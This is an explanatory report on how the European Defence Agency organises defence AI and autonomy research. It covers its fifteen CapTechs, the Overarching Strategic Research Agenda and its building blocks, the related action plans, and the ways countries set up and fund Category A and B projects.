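# How the European Defence Agency organises AI research: CapTechs, the Overarching Strategic Research Agenda and joint projects

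## The agency and its research groups

The European Defence Agency (EDA) is the European Union body through which national defence ministries plan and run joint work on military equipment, technology and research. The Council of the EU, where ministers of the national governments meet, created it in July 2004. The agency is based in Brussels, and all 27 EU countries take part. It is intergovernmental, meaning it works for the defence ministries and cannot oblige any of them to join a research project.

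The agency's research covers AI, autonomous systems, radar, armour and satellites, among other fields. New ideas usually come through standing expert groups called Capability Technology Groups (CapTechs), made up of officials and specialists from companies and universities. The ministries then agree on priorities, and the countries interested in a particular project pay for it.

The European Defence Agency's general budget for 2027 is €78 million, 8.7% more than in 2026, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *EU agrees on eight areas for defence cooperation* (2026). It mainly covers staff, meetings and outside studies. Research projects normally have separate budgets. Since 2004 the agency has managed more than 280 research projects, worth over €1.4 billion.

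### Governance and legal powers

The agency's statute is the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/1835* (2015). Under this statute, the agency answers to the Council, which issues guidelines unanimously. The EU's High Representative for Foreign Affairs and Security Policy, currently Kaja Kallas, heads the agency, and its chief executive, André Denk, runs it day to day.

The Steering Board makes the agency's decisions. Each participating country has one representative on it, who can commit their government, and the European Commission has a non-voting member. The High Representative chairs the Board, which should meet at least twice a year at the level of defence ministers. These meetings tend to be held alongside the ministers' meetings in the Council, as in September 2026, when the Board met alongside the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Defence)* (2026).

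Most decisions need only a qualified majority, with votes weighted by the formula in the EU treaty, but the general budget needs unanimity. Even when a majority would be enough, the Board does not vote if a government declares that it opposes the decision for important and stated reasons of national policy. The matter can then go to the Council, where every government must agree. One country can therefore hold up much of what the agency might do as a whole, which may help explain why most of its research runs in small groups of volunteers.

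The Board can also meet in other compositions. The important one for research is the meeting of the Research and Technology Directors, the officials responsible for defence research in the national ministries. In December 2018, for example, they approved a revision of the Overarching Strategic Research Agenda (OSRA), the agency's shared list of research priorities.

Article 5 of the statute sets out the agency's research tasks. It may promote research that serves future military needs, start joint work through studies and projects, and manage research contracts. It also works with the Commission so that defence and civil research complement each other. These tasks do not reduce national governments' powers over defence. The agency has no large research fund to spend as it sees fit. Its general budget covers running costs, outside advice and activities that benefit every participating country,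 and it can pay for a particular project only if the Board agrees unanimously that the project clearly benefits them all.

The statute appears not to have changed since 2015. The consolidated text in the EU's legal database lists one correction, from December of that year, and no amendments. The preamble still describes Denmark as outside the agency, but Denmark has since joined, as Defence Industry Europe reported in *Denmark joins the European Defence Agency*. Denmark could join without a new statute because any EU country can become a member by notifying the Council.

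Ministers have instead changed the agency's direction through reviews. In 2024 all 27 defence ministers approved a Long-Term Review, which, as GovConExec reported, set five core tasks. The European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives them as follows:

1. identifying priorities that the countries share;
2. enabling joint research, technology and innovation;
3. harmonising military requirements and developing capabilities together;
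4. combining demand so that countries can buy together;
5. giving defence ministries a coherent voice in EU policy, civilian as well as military.

In May 2026 ministers went further and agreed to strengthen the agency in steps over three years. Research, technology and innovation came first among five lines of action. According to the European Defence Agency (2026), the first phase concentrates on innovation, trials of new technology under operational conditions, and joint procurement. The CapTechs mostly handle research that is further from use, so it is unclear how much of the extra effort will reach them.

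### The fifteen CapTechs

Each CapTech covers one area of technology. Its members look for gaps in what is available to European armed forces and try to set up joint research projects to fill them. The European Defence Agency keeps this work separate from its capability groups, in which military planners and experts agree on what the armed forces need and write common requirements. For example, a CapTech would handle a new method for combining data from several sensors, while a capability group would handle a common specification for a drone that several ministries want to buy.

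The European Defence Agency lists fifteen CapTechs, and the same fifteen appear in its annual report for 2025. The table compares them with the March 2019 structure in the agency's *Overarching Strategic Research Agenda (OSRA)* (2019). The last column gives the AI and autonomy work that the agency mentioned among each group's highlights for 2025.

| CapTech in 2026 | Status in 2019 | AI and autonomy work in the 2025 highlights |
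|---|---|---|
| Technologies, Components and Modules | CapTech | None mentioned |
| Radio Frequency Sensors Technologies | CapTech | None mentioned |
| Electro Optical Sensors Technologies | CapTech | None mentioned |
| Communication Information Systems and Networks | CapTech | Planned study of generative AI for defence |
| Materials and Structures | CapTech | None mentioned |
| Missiles and Munitions | CapTech, under the name Ammunition Technology | Study of AI in missiles and munitions |
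| Aerial Systems | CapTech | Autonomous air-to-air refuelling |
| Ground Systems | CapTech | None mentioned |
| Guidance, Navigation and Control | CapTech | Autonomous navigation; swarms of unmanned vehicles |
| Naval Systems | CapTech | Swarms of autonomous underwater vehicles |
| Simulation Technologies | CapTech, under a longer name | AI-based drone prototyping; AI forecasting of weather on Earth and in space |
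| CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and Human Factors | CapTech | None mentioned |
| Cyber Research & Technology | Working group | Protection of autonomous systems against enemy interference |
| Energy and Environment | Working group | None mentioned |
| Space | Did not exist | Autonomous monitoring of objects in orbit |

None of the fifteen groups has AI as its subject, but eight reported AI or autonomy work for 2025. The true number is probably higher, because the agency described each group in only a few sentences. Ground Systems is a likely omission, since by 2019 its topics included cooperation between manned and unmanned systems with different levels of autonomy.

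The number of CapTechs has grown as some subjects became too large for their original groups. In 2016 there were twelve CapTechs and one working group, on energy and environment, and the European Defence Agency (2016) still included cyber defence in the CapTech on communication and information systems. By 2019 cyber research had its own working group, and both working groups have since become CapTechs. The simulation group used to cover space and was still handling satellite reconnaissance in 2019. CapTech Space started work in 2023 (the agency also gives 2022 as its starting year). It is now the largest CapTech, with more than 600 experts according to the European Defence Agency.

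Unlike cyber and space, AI has no CapTech of its own. In 2016, members of the simulation CapTech saw potential in AI for military decision-making. By 2019 it was also a research topic in the CapTech on communication and information systems, and it has since spread to others. An AI proposal therefore goes to the CapTech that covers its military application. For example, work on underwater swarms belongs with Naval Systems, and work on processing satellite images belongs with Space.

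This helps by tying AI research to a use from the start, but it is less convenient for questions that every application shares, such as how to test a learning system or where to find secure training data. Such questions are discussed in the Autonomous Systems Community of Interest, a forum that the agency set up in 2024 to exchange knowledge and speed up development. The forum is not one of the CapTechs and now has over 1,200 members. At its meeting in Tallinn in November 2025, participants discussed secure datasets, standard training methods and testing frameworks.

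### Membership and how to join

Every CapTech has three kinds of member. Each participating country has a national coordinator (CNC), who represents it and handles the group's business at home. Governmental experts (CGE) come from ministries, the armed forces and public research organisations. Non-governmental experts (CnGE) come from companies, universities and other research institutes. An EDA official, the moderator, organises and chairs the meetings. Agency staff are limited to less than ten years of service in total, so a long-running research topic may well continue after its moderator has left.

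Besides giving advice, non-governmental experts may propose projects and studies because a new technology has become available, which the agency calls "technology push". They may also respond to requests that begin with a military need ("capability pull"). Their influence has limits, though. In CapTech Space, the national coordinators discuss which technologies could lead to a multinational project, in consultation with the other members.

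To join a CapTech, a company or university writes to its moderator or registers online. The request then goes to the national coordinator of the applicant's country, who must approve it before the applicant can become a member or take part in a CapTech event.

An application can fail at this stage. The agency's description of membership gives no criteria for the coordinator's decision and no way to appeal a refusal, and the moderator cannot admit an expert without the coordinator. In Belgium, DIRS's *European Defence Agency (EDA)*, a guide to the CapTechs for Belgian applicants, refers anyone who has problems to the Belgian coordinator. The coordinator also approves the request, so it makes sense for an applicant to speak to them before applying. Delays matter too, because an expert who misses one meeting of a group that meets three times a year will wait about four months for the next.

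### CapTech Information as an example

The CapTech on Communication Information Systems and Networks, or CapTech Information, deals with military communications, from single devices to whole networks. It also covers information systems, from collecting and processing data to combining, analysing and presenting it. It no longer covers cyber defence.

The group meets three times a year for at most two days each time, according to the European Defence Agency. Workshops and seminars may take place alongside these meetings. At workshops, members produce a specific output, such as a project plan or a list of topics for a call for proposals. At seminars, members learn from invited specialists about a technology and its possible uses in defence.

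Most of the group's work falls between technology readiness levels (TRL) 2 and 6, although higher levels are possible. The TRL scale describes how close a technology is to use:

| TRL | What researchers or developers have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed a basic principle |
| 2 | Formulated a concept for using it |
| 3 | Shown by experiment that the concept can work |
| 4 | Validated the technology in a laboratory |
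| 5 | Validated it in conditions like those of its intended use |
| 6 | Demonstrated it in such conditions |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in an operational setting |
| 8 | Completed and qualified the system |
| 9 | Proven the system in use |

A typical project in CapTech Information therefore begins once a concept exists and ends before a prototype reaches an operational setting. For example, a model that identifies radio signals is at about level 4 if it works on recordings in a laboratory. For it to reach level 6, its developers would have to demonstrate it in conditions similar to the crowded and hostile radio environment where soldiers would use it.

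The group plans its work in a Strategic Research Agenda (SRA), which has nine priorities. One is using AI and big data to improve information processing. Others could involve AI methods but do not mention them, such as cognitive radio, in which a radio senses the available frequencies and adapts to them. The group's 2016 list of priorities did not include AI.

Any member, governmental or not, can propose a project, workshop or seminar at any meeting. The idea needs detail and a clear expression of interest to progress. If it lacks them, the moderator keeps it on file and later either relaunches it or drops it permanently. The European Defence Agency describes almost the same procedure for another group, CapTech Materials and Structures. The procedure does not specify whose interest counts, but companies and universities cannot set up an EDA project themselves, so an idea that interests other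 engineers but no defence ministry is unlikely to progress.

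## How a research need becomes an agreed priority

An idea from a CapTech becomes a shared European priority when it enters the Overarching Strategic Research Agenda (OSRA). The OSRA combines the CapTechs' research plans and links them to military needs. It consists of Technology Building Blocks (TBBs), each of which describes one research priority and has its own roadmap. A TBB does not include funding, so countries still have to decide whether to pay for a project. However, a ministry official looking for partners can point to a priority that other countries have already accepted.

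### Origin and purpose

By 2016 every CapTech had a Strategic Research Agenda (SRA) with technology roadmaps. The European Defence Agency was developing the Overarching Strategic Research Agenda (OSRA) so that all CapTechs would plan their research in the same systematic way. It had also put considerable effort into working out how research related to the Capability Development Plan, in which EU countries agree on what their armed forces will need.

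The European Defence Agency's *OSRA*, an undated brochure that seems to come from the same period, describes the planned changes. Each SRA would still make sense on its own, but all would use the same terms, template, planning horizon and update cycle. The groups would edit their plans in an online tool, which would make frequent updates easier.

The European Defence Agency (2018) explained that the method works in two directions. The top-down direction runs from a military need to technologies that could meet it. For example, if a navy needs to find mines faster, a CapTech asks which sensors or algorithms would help. The bottom-up direction runs from a new technology, such as a better way of recognising objects in images, to military tasks that it could improve.

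### From trends to building blocks

According to the brochure, a CapTech updates its plan in roughly these steps:

1. Members collect and analyse information on trends and needs, both in research and in military operations.
2. They review the group's area of responsibility, meaning the technologies that it should monitor and for which it may suggest research.
3. They set these technologies against military tasks in a matrix and identify where research is needed.
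4. They define TBBs and place them on the matrix.
5. They propose a vision, a strategy and a roadmap for each TBB.
6. They draft the new SRA, and the participating countries review it.
7. They coordinate the result with other CapTechs and with the OSRA.

Company and university experts help to form the group's vision, but the method reserves the authorship of the SRA for governmental experts.

The matrix in step 3 is where the two directions meet. Its rows come from the agency's technology taxonomy, which has four levels:

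- **A:** underpinning technologies;
- **B:** technologies related to systems;
- **C:** whole systems and products;
- **D:** supplementary areas that do not fit the other levels.

A computing method would probably belong at level A, for instance, and a complete vehicle at level C. The columns come from the Generic Military Task List, a standard list of what armed forces may have to do. The brochure includes a small sample with eight tasks: three under "Command" (1.1, 1.3 and 1.4), three under "Inform" (2.1, 2.2 and 2.3) and two under "Protect" (4.2 and 4.3). A cross links a technology to a task. The sample has three technologies:

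| Technology code | Level | Number of the eight tasks with a cross |
|---|---|---|
| A 01.01 | Underpinning | 4 |
| A 01.08 | Underpinning | 2 |
| B 02.05 | Systems-related | 3 |

The brochure does not explain the codes, but each row shows the tasks for which one technology matters. Technology A 01.01 matters for half of the tasks, so research on it could have several military uses, while A 01.08 matters for only two. Each column shows the technologies on which one task depends. An empty column would suggest that the group has little to offer for that task.

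When the members define the TBBs, they have to judge how much a technology would help and whether European forces are short of it, because a cross does not indicate either.

### What a building block contains

A TBB brings together the technological developments that would provide a useful function and so help to close a present or future gap in military capability. It is usually broader than a single project. The method has three kinds:

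- A **specific CapTech TBB** needs research from only one group.
- A **cross-CapTech TBB** affects other groups too, and at least two of them can carry it out together.
- An **OSRA TBB** serves a wide range of military needs and falls within the responsibilities of several groups.

The broader kinds of TBB would suit AI, which has no CapTech of its own. But the agency assigns every TBB to a single group in its public list, which does not show which kind each one is.

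Each TBB record covers the technology gap, its relevance to military capability and the technology readiness level. It also lists links with other TBBs and related projects inside and outside the agency. In March 2019 the European Defence Agency was still preparing roadmaps for the TBBs, with plans for suitable sources of funding. Its *Capability Technology Areas (CapTechs)* now describes each TBB as having a roadmap with concrete project ideas.

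The online tool also ranks the TBBs against several criteria, to help countries choose priorities and find funding. The brochure does not give the criteria or their weights. The TBBs on the public list are numbered in sequence through the groups, so the numbers do not appear to be ranks.

The research directors approved 139 technology building blocks in December 2018. A later poster, the European Defence Agency's *OSRA Technology Building Blocks*, lists 136 and does not explain the difference. Some topics may have been merged or renamed. For instance, the agency gave "Underwater Communication Systems" as an example in 2019, while the poster has a broader entry on surface and underwater communication and sensor networks. The poster is undated, but it probably dates from before 2023 because it has no Space group.

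### The AI and autonomy building blocks

Eleven of the 136 titles on the poster refer to AI, autonomy, robots, or radios and radars that adapt to their surroundings. The table lists them with a short explanation of each.

| CapTech | Building block | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial Systems | Autonomous air vehicle operation | Aircraft that need little or no human control |
| CBRN and Human Factors | Human autonomy teaming | People working with autonomous machines |
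| Cyber Research & Technology | Autonomous cyber response capabilities | Software that reacts to attacks by itself |
| Communication Information Systems and Networks | Information process enhancement by using AI and big data | Processing large amounts of military information |
| Communication Information Systems and Networks | Cognitive radio | Radios that adapt to the available frequencies |
| Ground Systems | Manned/unmanned teaming and adaptive cooperation | Crewed and uncrewed systems working together |
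| Naval Systems | Increased autonomy and robotics | Vessels and robots that need less human control |
| Guidance, Navigation and Control | Multi-robot control and cooperation | Coordinating several robots, including swarms |
| Guidance, Navigation and Control | Autonomous and automated guidance, navigation, control and decision-making | Vehicles that choose their own route or action |
| Radio Frequency Sensors Technologies | Cognitive radars | Radars that adapt their signals to what they detect |
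| Simulation Technologies | AI and big data for decision-making support | Tools that help commanders compare options |

Only two of these titles mention AI, but probably many more TBBs involve it. Target recognition, image processing and predictive maintenance, for example, now often rely on machine learning. The Missiles and Munitions group has no title in the table, yet it had an AI study under way in 2025. An applicant should therefore search the list for the military problem as well as the term "AI".

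### Following one building block

The technology building block (TBB) "Information process enhancement by using AI and big data" belongs to the CapTech on Communication Information Systems and Networks, which numbers it TBB07. AI was not among the group's research priorities in 2016, but in 2018 the research directors approved 139 TBBs, including this one.

According to the European Defence Agency, the group started its present list from the main operational challenges in the short, medium and long term. Its members turned the resulting priorities into TBB descriptions, then wrote roadmaps with technical recommendations for projects. The AI topic fits the group's work on information systems, and its military purpose falls mainly under the Command and Inform areas of the task list.

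The group's portfolio includes two AI projects. CLAUDIA is developing software to analyse military scenarios, especially hybrid warfare, in which an opponent combines military and other forms of pressure. CRAI is investigating how AI could help communications and radar systems sense and use the radio spectrum. The agency does not state which TBB led to either project. CLAUDIA seems the closer match for TBB07, while CRAI could equally have come from the TBB on cognitive radio.

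The steps in between are hard to check from outside because the agency's public pages do not give the technology gap behind TBB07, its starting readiness level, its rank or its roadmap. The group shares its information in an online workspace, and a company or university can ask the moderator or its national coordinator for access.

### Revisions since 2023

In November 2023, defence ministers approved 22 new Capability Development Priorities. Fourteen concern the five military domains, and the other eight cover capabilities that support all of them, such as logistics. The priorities were meant to inform the research agenda, according to Defence Industry Europe's *EU Defence Ministers agree to prioritise 22 military capabilities* (2023). The European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2023* places the Overarching Strategic Research Agenda (OSRA) beside the revised Capability Development Plan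 in the agency's framework for setting priorities.

The European Defence Agency updated the OSRA in 2025 to match joint research to countries' long-term operational needs. The agency also linked the OSRA to its Hub for EU Defence Innovation (HEDI), which tests new technologies and tries to bring them into use quickly. The simulation group's TBBs now include swarm operations and quantum-based simulation.

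The agency does not appear to have published a full list of the revised TBBs, so it is unclear whether any of them covers large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. At the end of 2025 the information group was still planning a study of generative AI for defence, about three years after such models came into wide public use. The study may lead to a new priority, but the agency has not announced one.

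It is also unclear whether any TBB covers AI assurance, which means showing that an AI system is safe and reliable enough to use. The closest title on the older poster is about common European benchmarks for validation and verification, and it belongs to the radar group. The agency has dealt with AI assurance mainly through separate action plans.

### How the action plans relate to the OSRA

Three action plans cover subjects that cut across the CapTechs. Two of them deal directly with AI and autonomy and include matters, such as standards and certification, that a research agenda would not normally cover.

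The AI Action Plan was approved in 2020. While preparing it, the agency held an online workshop for more than 230 participants from industry and 20 EU countries. Army Recognition's *European Defence Agency workshop with industry on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the agency also intended at the time to produce a Strategic Research Agenda for AI. AI projects and roadmaps for Technology Building Blocks were to follow, so the plan was meant to feed into the OSRA. No separate AI agenda seems to be public.

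The European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2024* lists the main subjects of the first AI Action Plan as common terms for AI, a shared EU data space, trusted AI and standards. A working group of 70 experts later wrote a white paper on trustworthiness, which the agency is using to prepare a second plan.

The Action Plan on Autonomous Systems followed in January 2024. Its main driver is the 2023 Capability Development Priorities, according to the European Defence Agency's *The EDA Action Plan on Autonomous Systems* (2024). The plan has three phases of about five years each and concentrates on three military uses:

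- swarms that carry out long-term surveillance;
- swarms that move supplies;
- crewed and uncrewed systems that deliver firepower together.

In each case the systems should work across land, air and sea. The first large projects are supposed to reach readiness level 6, and later ones should reach higher levels.

This plan covers much more than the titles in the OSRA. For example, the TBB on multi-robot control concerns how several machines cooperate, but the action plan also covers testing and certifying such a group and making it compatible with other countries' equipment. The agency warns that traditional testing becomes unworkable for systems that learn, because testers cannot cover every situation in advance. It therefore proposes databases for training models, new ways to test AI algorithms, and certification methods that account for risk.

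The European Defence Agency says its Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Action Plan complements the Overarching Strategic Research Agenda by giving governments information about new trends and technologies. The plan could therefore bring a new AI method to a ministry's attention before any CapTech has written a Technology Building Block for it.

### Does the method link research to military need?

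The method at least makes CapTech members state a military reason for each priority. Without the matrix, engineers could recommend a technology simply because it was new. Governments also review the priorities, and their research directors approved the 2018 list.

However, the groups that want to do the research also fill in the matrix and define the TBBs. Almost any useful technology will help with some military task, so a link in the matrix is a weak test. A stricter test would be whether the method ever leads a group to drop a favoured topic or take up a neglected one. The agency has not published the rejected proposals or rankings that would show this.

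The information group allows a rough comparison, because its priorities from before the OSRA are public. Five of its nine present TBBs closely match topics on the 2016 list:

- information from different kinds of sources;
- the security of coalition networks;
- cognitive radio;
- the detection and analysis of enemy communications;
- long-range communications.

The other four are AI and big data, the tactical cloud, the Internet of Things (networks of connected devices) and software-defined networking.

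The five older topics may have stayed on the list because the military still needs them. Any force that operates abroad will continue to need long-range communications, for example. The four newer topics were all major trends in civilian computing, which suggests that new technology influenced the list at least as much as new military needs did. This is only one group out of fifteen, but its list looks more like an update of existing interests than a new list drawn up from military requirements.

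Some of the activities proposed in the autonomy plan come from a list of possible future topics for the European Defence Fund, the EU's main programme for joint defence research and development. The agency did not mark where these activities came from, so that countries could choose later whether to use the Fund or an agency project. This makes it harder for outsiders to trace a topic back to a military need.

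### Who sets the research agenda?

Industry's influence on EU defence research is disputed. Csernatoni (2021), in *The EU's Defense Ambitions*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, argued that defence companies had gained a central role in setting the priorities for this research. The paper concentrates on expert groups that advised the European Commission and on research funded from the EU budget, rather than on the OSRA.

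Csernatoni pointed to a series of these groups. Finmeccanica, EADS, Diehl and Thales all had representatives on advisory bodies for security research in 2003 and 2005. Another group began work on defence research in 2015, with members from companies including Airbus, BAE Systems, Indra and Saab. Its 2016 report strongly influenced the Commission's first defence research programmes, which led to the European Defence Fund. The agency was also involved through its chief executive at the time, Jorge Domecq, who sat in the 2015 group on behalf of the High Representative.

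In Csernatoni's view, these groups mattered because they worked while officials were still deciding what to fund. Companies could help define the problem and then benefit from the money for solving it. Civil society had no meaningful representation, and the public could find out little about the discussions. Csernatoni also cited a 2014 study for the European Parliament, which found that EU security research had mainly been at the "service of industry rather than society". However, Csernatoni acknowledged that companies do not act as a single bloc, because they compete and have different national loyalties.

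The European Defence Agency wants companies and universities involved because they know what is technically possible, what is likely to come next and where production may be difficult. According to Army Recognition, the agency considered their participation particularly important in the early stages of drafting an AI research agenda. It also argues that regular discussion with non-governmental members, who can propose solutions to governments' needs, encourages countries to work together.

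Governments have more formal control over the OSRA than they would over an advisory group's report. National coordinators decide which outside experts may join a CapTech, governmental experts issue its research plan, and the participating countries review that plan. These rules are a fairly good answer to the charge that companies decide the priorities.

The rules address the concern about early influence less convincingly. A ministry with few AI specialists may have to choose from options that companies have largely written, and the public list of TBBs does not show who proposed each one. The rules also do little for public scrutiny, since the CapTechs have no places specifically for parliaments or civil society groups.

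## How countries set up and pay for a joint project

An AI topic in the OSRA comes with no funding, so its supporters have to find governments that will pay for the work. Governments usually pay through an ad hoc project, which has its own members and rules and normally its own budget. Articles 17 and 19 to 23 of the Council of the EU's statute for the agency set out the procedure. A Category A project includes every participating country that does not opt out, while a Category B project includes only the countries that opt in.

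### Category A and Category B

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | One or more governments, or the agency's chief executive | One or more governments |
| Who takes part | Every country that does not opt out | Countries that opt in and that the initiators accept |
| Role of the Steering Board | Must approve the project | Has one month to stop it |
| Who sets the budget and rules | Contributing countries, meeting within the Board | Contributing countries |
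| How a country joins later | No specific procedure | Contributing countries decide within two months |

In both categories, the proposers tell the Board the planned budget, any money they expect from outsiders, and the value the agency would add. The added value affects the cost because, according to the statute's preamble, a project can be exempt from value added tax only if the agency does more than buy goods or services for the countries. At a tax rate of 20%, the exemption would save €1 million on a €5 million contract.

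Category A suits work that nearly every ministry needs, such as a common method for testing military AI. The contributing countries agree on a formula, called a key, for dividing the cost, and the Board can set up a committee of their delegates to supervise the work. One government can block the Board's vote on grounds of national policy and so hold up a project for everyone, even though it could have opted out instead.

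In Category B, the initiators only have to inform the Board. Their project becomes an agency project unless the Board decides otherwise within a month. An opponent would have to get the Board to decide against it, and the initiators could presumably cite national policy themselves to prevent that vote.

All the other participating countries must be told about a Category B project in good time, including the terms on which they could join. The initiators should try to include as many countries as possible, but they decide who takes part. A country that applies later has no right to join. The existing contributors have two months to decide and must take account of the terms they announced at the start. A ministry that is interested but has no money yet should therefore try to influence those terms early.

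Category B is the most common form, according to the Belgian guide by DIRS. This is probably because 27 ministries rarely want the same research in the same year. Two or three can go ahead without waiting for the others, and the countries that pay control the budget. A small group may also find it easier to share sensitive material, such as the radar recordings needed to train a model. However, ministries with money and specialists choose most of the topics, and a smaller ministry may have to accept a project that others have already designed.

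### Outside partners and EU money

Countries and organisations outside the agency can also contribute to either kind of project. The contributing countries settle the terms with the outside partner. If the agency needs its own arrangement with that partner, the Steering Board approves it by qualified majority.

Norway makes the most use of its cooperation agreement with the agency. It took part in more than 30 strands of work in 2025, particularly in research, according to the European Defence Agency. Switzerland also concentrates on research and innovation.

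The EU budget can contribute too, and the European Commission then takes part in decisions about the project's rules and money. The agency already manages both a Commission grant and direct payments from interested governments for European Command and Control, a project on information-sharing and decision-making for military operations.

### The two agreements

A joint research project needs two agreements, which the parties negotiate in parallel:

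- **The project agreement** is between the contributing countries. Each defence ministry signs for its government. The agreement sets out what each country will contribute, in cash or in kind, and any contribution from industry.
- **The research contract** is between the European Defence Agency and the consortium, the group of companies and research institutes that will do the work.

The consortium's members come from the contributing countries and, according to DIRS, must also belong to the CapTechs. The two agreements therefore depend on each other. If a ministry withdraws, its companies will probably lose their place, and the others will have to redistribute the work.

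Article 17 lets the Steering Board authorise the agency to sign contracts and collect the countries' money in advance. A project's budget can also cover the agency's costs of running the project. Articles 19 to 23 do not settle who owns the results, so the parties to an AI project should agree early who may use the trained model, its code and the data.

Ministries that want to fund a project together may have trouble paying at the same time because their budget cycles differ. The agency's Cooperative Financial Mechanism lets one country advance money to another and gives access to short-term loans from the European Investment Bank. It also lets countries carry unspent money into the next year. Only one country used it in 2025, although several others expressed interest.

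### An example with invented figures

Suppose Belgium, Spain and Finland want software that finds mines in sonar images. Their consortium consists of a Belgian firm, a Spanish research institute and a Finnish firm. The work costs €1 million in Belgium, €2 million in Spain and €1.5 million in Finland. The Belgian navy also provides recordings and staff time worth €0.2 million.

According to DIRS, Belgium asks participating Belgian industry to contribute at least 50%. The guide does not specify the base for this percentage, so the example uses half of the firm's own costs. It also assumes that Finland asks its company for 20%, that Spain asks for nothing, and that each ministry pays for the organisations from its own country, though the statute does not require ministries to do so.

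| Invented example, € million | Ministry, in cash | Ministry, in kind | Industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Spain | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Finland | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **3.7** | **0.2** | **0.8** | **4.7** |

The three countries inform the Steering Board on 1 March. If the Board does not object, their project becomes an agency project by 1 April. The ministries sign the project agreement, and the agency signs the research contract with the consortium. If Estonia asks to join on 1 June, the three countries have until 1 August to decide whether to let it in.

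The project is worth €4.7 million, but the ministries pay only €3.7 million in cash. The Belgian firm receives €0.5 million for work that costs €1 million, so it needs another reason to take part, such as a product it expects to sell later. If it could contribute only €0.4 million, it would have to reduce its work to €0.8 million or ask the ministry for an exception. A Belgian firm should therefore discuss its contribution with the national coordinator before promising the consortium a share of the work.

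Belgium seems to ask industry for much more than it usually contributes. At the end of 2025, the European Defence Agency put contributions to ad hoc projects at €450.7 million in cash and €52.6 million in kind, plus a further €33.8 million in cash and €41.9 million in kind from industry. Industry's share of the total is about 13%. The figures also cover projects to develop military equipment, so the share for research alone may differ.

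### Choosing between the sources of funding

A Category B project is one of several ways to pay for defence AI research:

| Route | Who pays | Who decides | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study from the agency's operational budget | All participating countries | The agency, within the budget and plans approved by the Steering Board | A small first look at a topic |
| Category B project | Contributing countries, sometimes with industry | Contributing countries | Research that a few ministries want and can pay for |
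| European Defence Fund (EDF) | The EU budget, sometimes with other money | The European Commission, after a call for proposals | A consortium whose idea fits a published call |
| Cooperation outside the agency | The countries involved | The countries involved | A permanent centre, or work with a partner outside the EU |

Studies funded from the European Defence Agency's operational budget are usually small and explore a topic or test whether an idea is feasible. Any company or research organisation that meets the specifications of the call can take part, so newcomers can join these studies more easily than a Category B project. But the whole operational budget was only €9.13 million in 2025, compared with about €243 million that countries paid into the project budgets the agency managed directly.

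The **European Defence Fund** (EDF) has far more money. According to the European Defence Agency, it is providing nearly €1 billion for its most recent cycle of projects, although this covers development as well as research. The EDF helps most when national research budgets are small, but applicants compete with other consortia, and the Commission's timetable may not match a ministry's needs. Category B gives ministries more control over the subject and the partners, but they have to provide the money themselves.

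The agency also manages some EDF projects for the Commission, acting as the granting authority. It had 24 of them at the end of 2024 and 42 a year later. Those 42 were worth over €300 million in total, or about €7 million each. Small and mid-sized companies and research organisations lead these projects, which focus on innovation and disruptive technology. In June 2025 the agency and the Commission signed a framework agreement that sets general terms for this work, which should shorten their yearly negotiations.

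These 42 projects are separate from the agency's Category A and B portfolio. The EU budget funds them, so their growth does not show that ministries have become more willing to pay for joint research themselves.

Small firms have had another option since October 2026, when ministers adopted the €115 million AGILE programme. It supports small and medium-sized companies developing new kinds of defence products (Council of the EU, *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation*, 2026). It may suit a company with a product already in development better than a group of ministries with a research question.

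Countries also cooperate on defence AI outside the agency. In November 2026, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden declared that they intended to join a new international centre for AI in defence (ICAID) in Rennes, France. onvista's *Fünf EU-Länder planen Zentrum für KI in der Verteidigung* (2026) reports that the centre should speed up the use of AI in military operations, and that other like-minded countries may join. The centre will work on developing and evaluating military AI and making different countries' systems compatible, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026).

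All five countries take part in the European Defence Agency, yet they chose a separate organisation. They may want a permanent institution, whereas an ad hoc project serves a particular purpose. They may also want a link with NATO, whose recognition the centre is seeking, according to Euronews' *France to spearhead new AI defence resilience centre with partners* (2026).

The centre should open in summer 2027. Its funding and membership were still undecided a week before the five countries' declaration, according to EconoTimes' *France Seeks NATO Recognition for Planned Rennes Defense AI Center* (2026). It could supply the CapTechs with ideas and test methods or compete with them for specialists and money.

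Two countries can also work together directly. Britain and Germany plan to develop military AI jointly in 2027, according to Euronews' *UK and Germany to jointly develop military AI* (2026). Britain has left the EU, so it could join an agency project only as an outside partner. A direct agreement avoids the need for that arrangement, but other EU countries have no right to hear about it in advance or ask to join.

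### How much research is running

The agency has managed more than 280 research projects since 2004, worth about €5 million each on average. The annual reports also show how much joint research was "running" or "under negotiation" at the end of each year. Running projects were already part of the agency's portfolio, while the parties were still working out those under negotiation.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
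|---|---|---|
| Under negotiation | 51 projects, €310 million | 82 projects, €490 million |
| Running | 68 projects, €371 million | 52 projects, €298 million |
| **Total** | **119 projects, €681 million** | **134 projects, €788 million** |
| Running share of total value | 54% | 38% |

The values of the running projects are the totals minus the value of projects under negotiation. The 2025 result is consistent with the €558 million that the European Defence Agency reports for all ad hoc projects, which is the sum of €298 million for research and €260 million for capability projects.

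The total grew by €107 million in 2025, but only because many more projects were under negotiation. The value of research projects already running fell by €73 million, about a fifth, and their number fell by 16, so more seem to have ended than started. Part of the fall could come from a change in counting, because the 2025 report specifies ad hoc projects and the 2024 report refers only to research projects.

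In its report for 2024, the European Defence Agency called the €681 million an "unprecedented level of investment", although almost half of it was still under negotiation. The total mainly reflects the countries' interest. The value of running projects is a better measure of how much research they have agreed to pay for.

The growing queue may be a sign of delay. DIRS warns applicants that preparing and negotiating a project takes "very long". The one-month and two-month limits in the statute are short, so most of the time probably goes into finding money and agreeing on the work and the contracts. But the queue could also have grown because ministries proposed many new projects late in the year. The agency's reports do not give the number of the 51 projects from the end of 2024 that had started by the end of 2025, which would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

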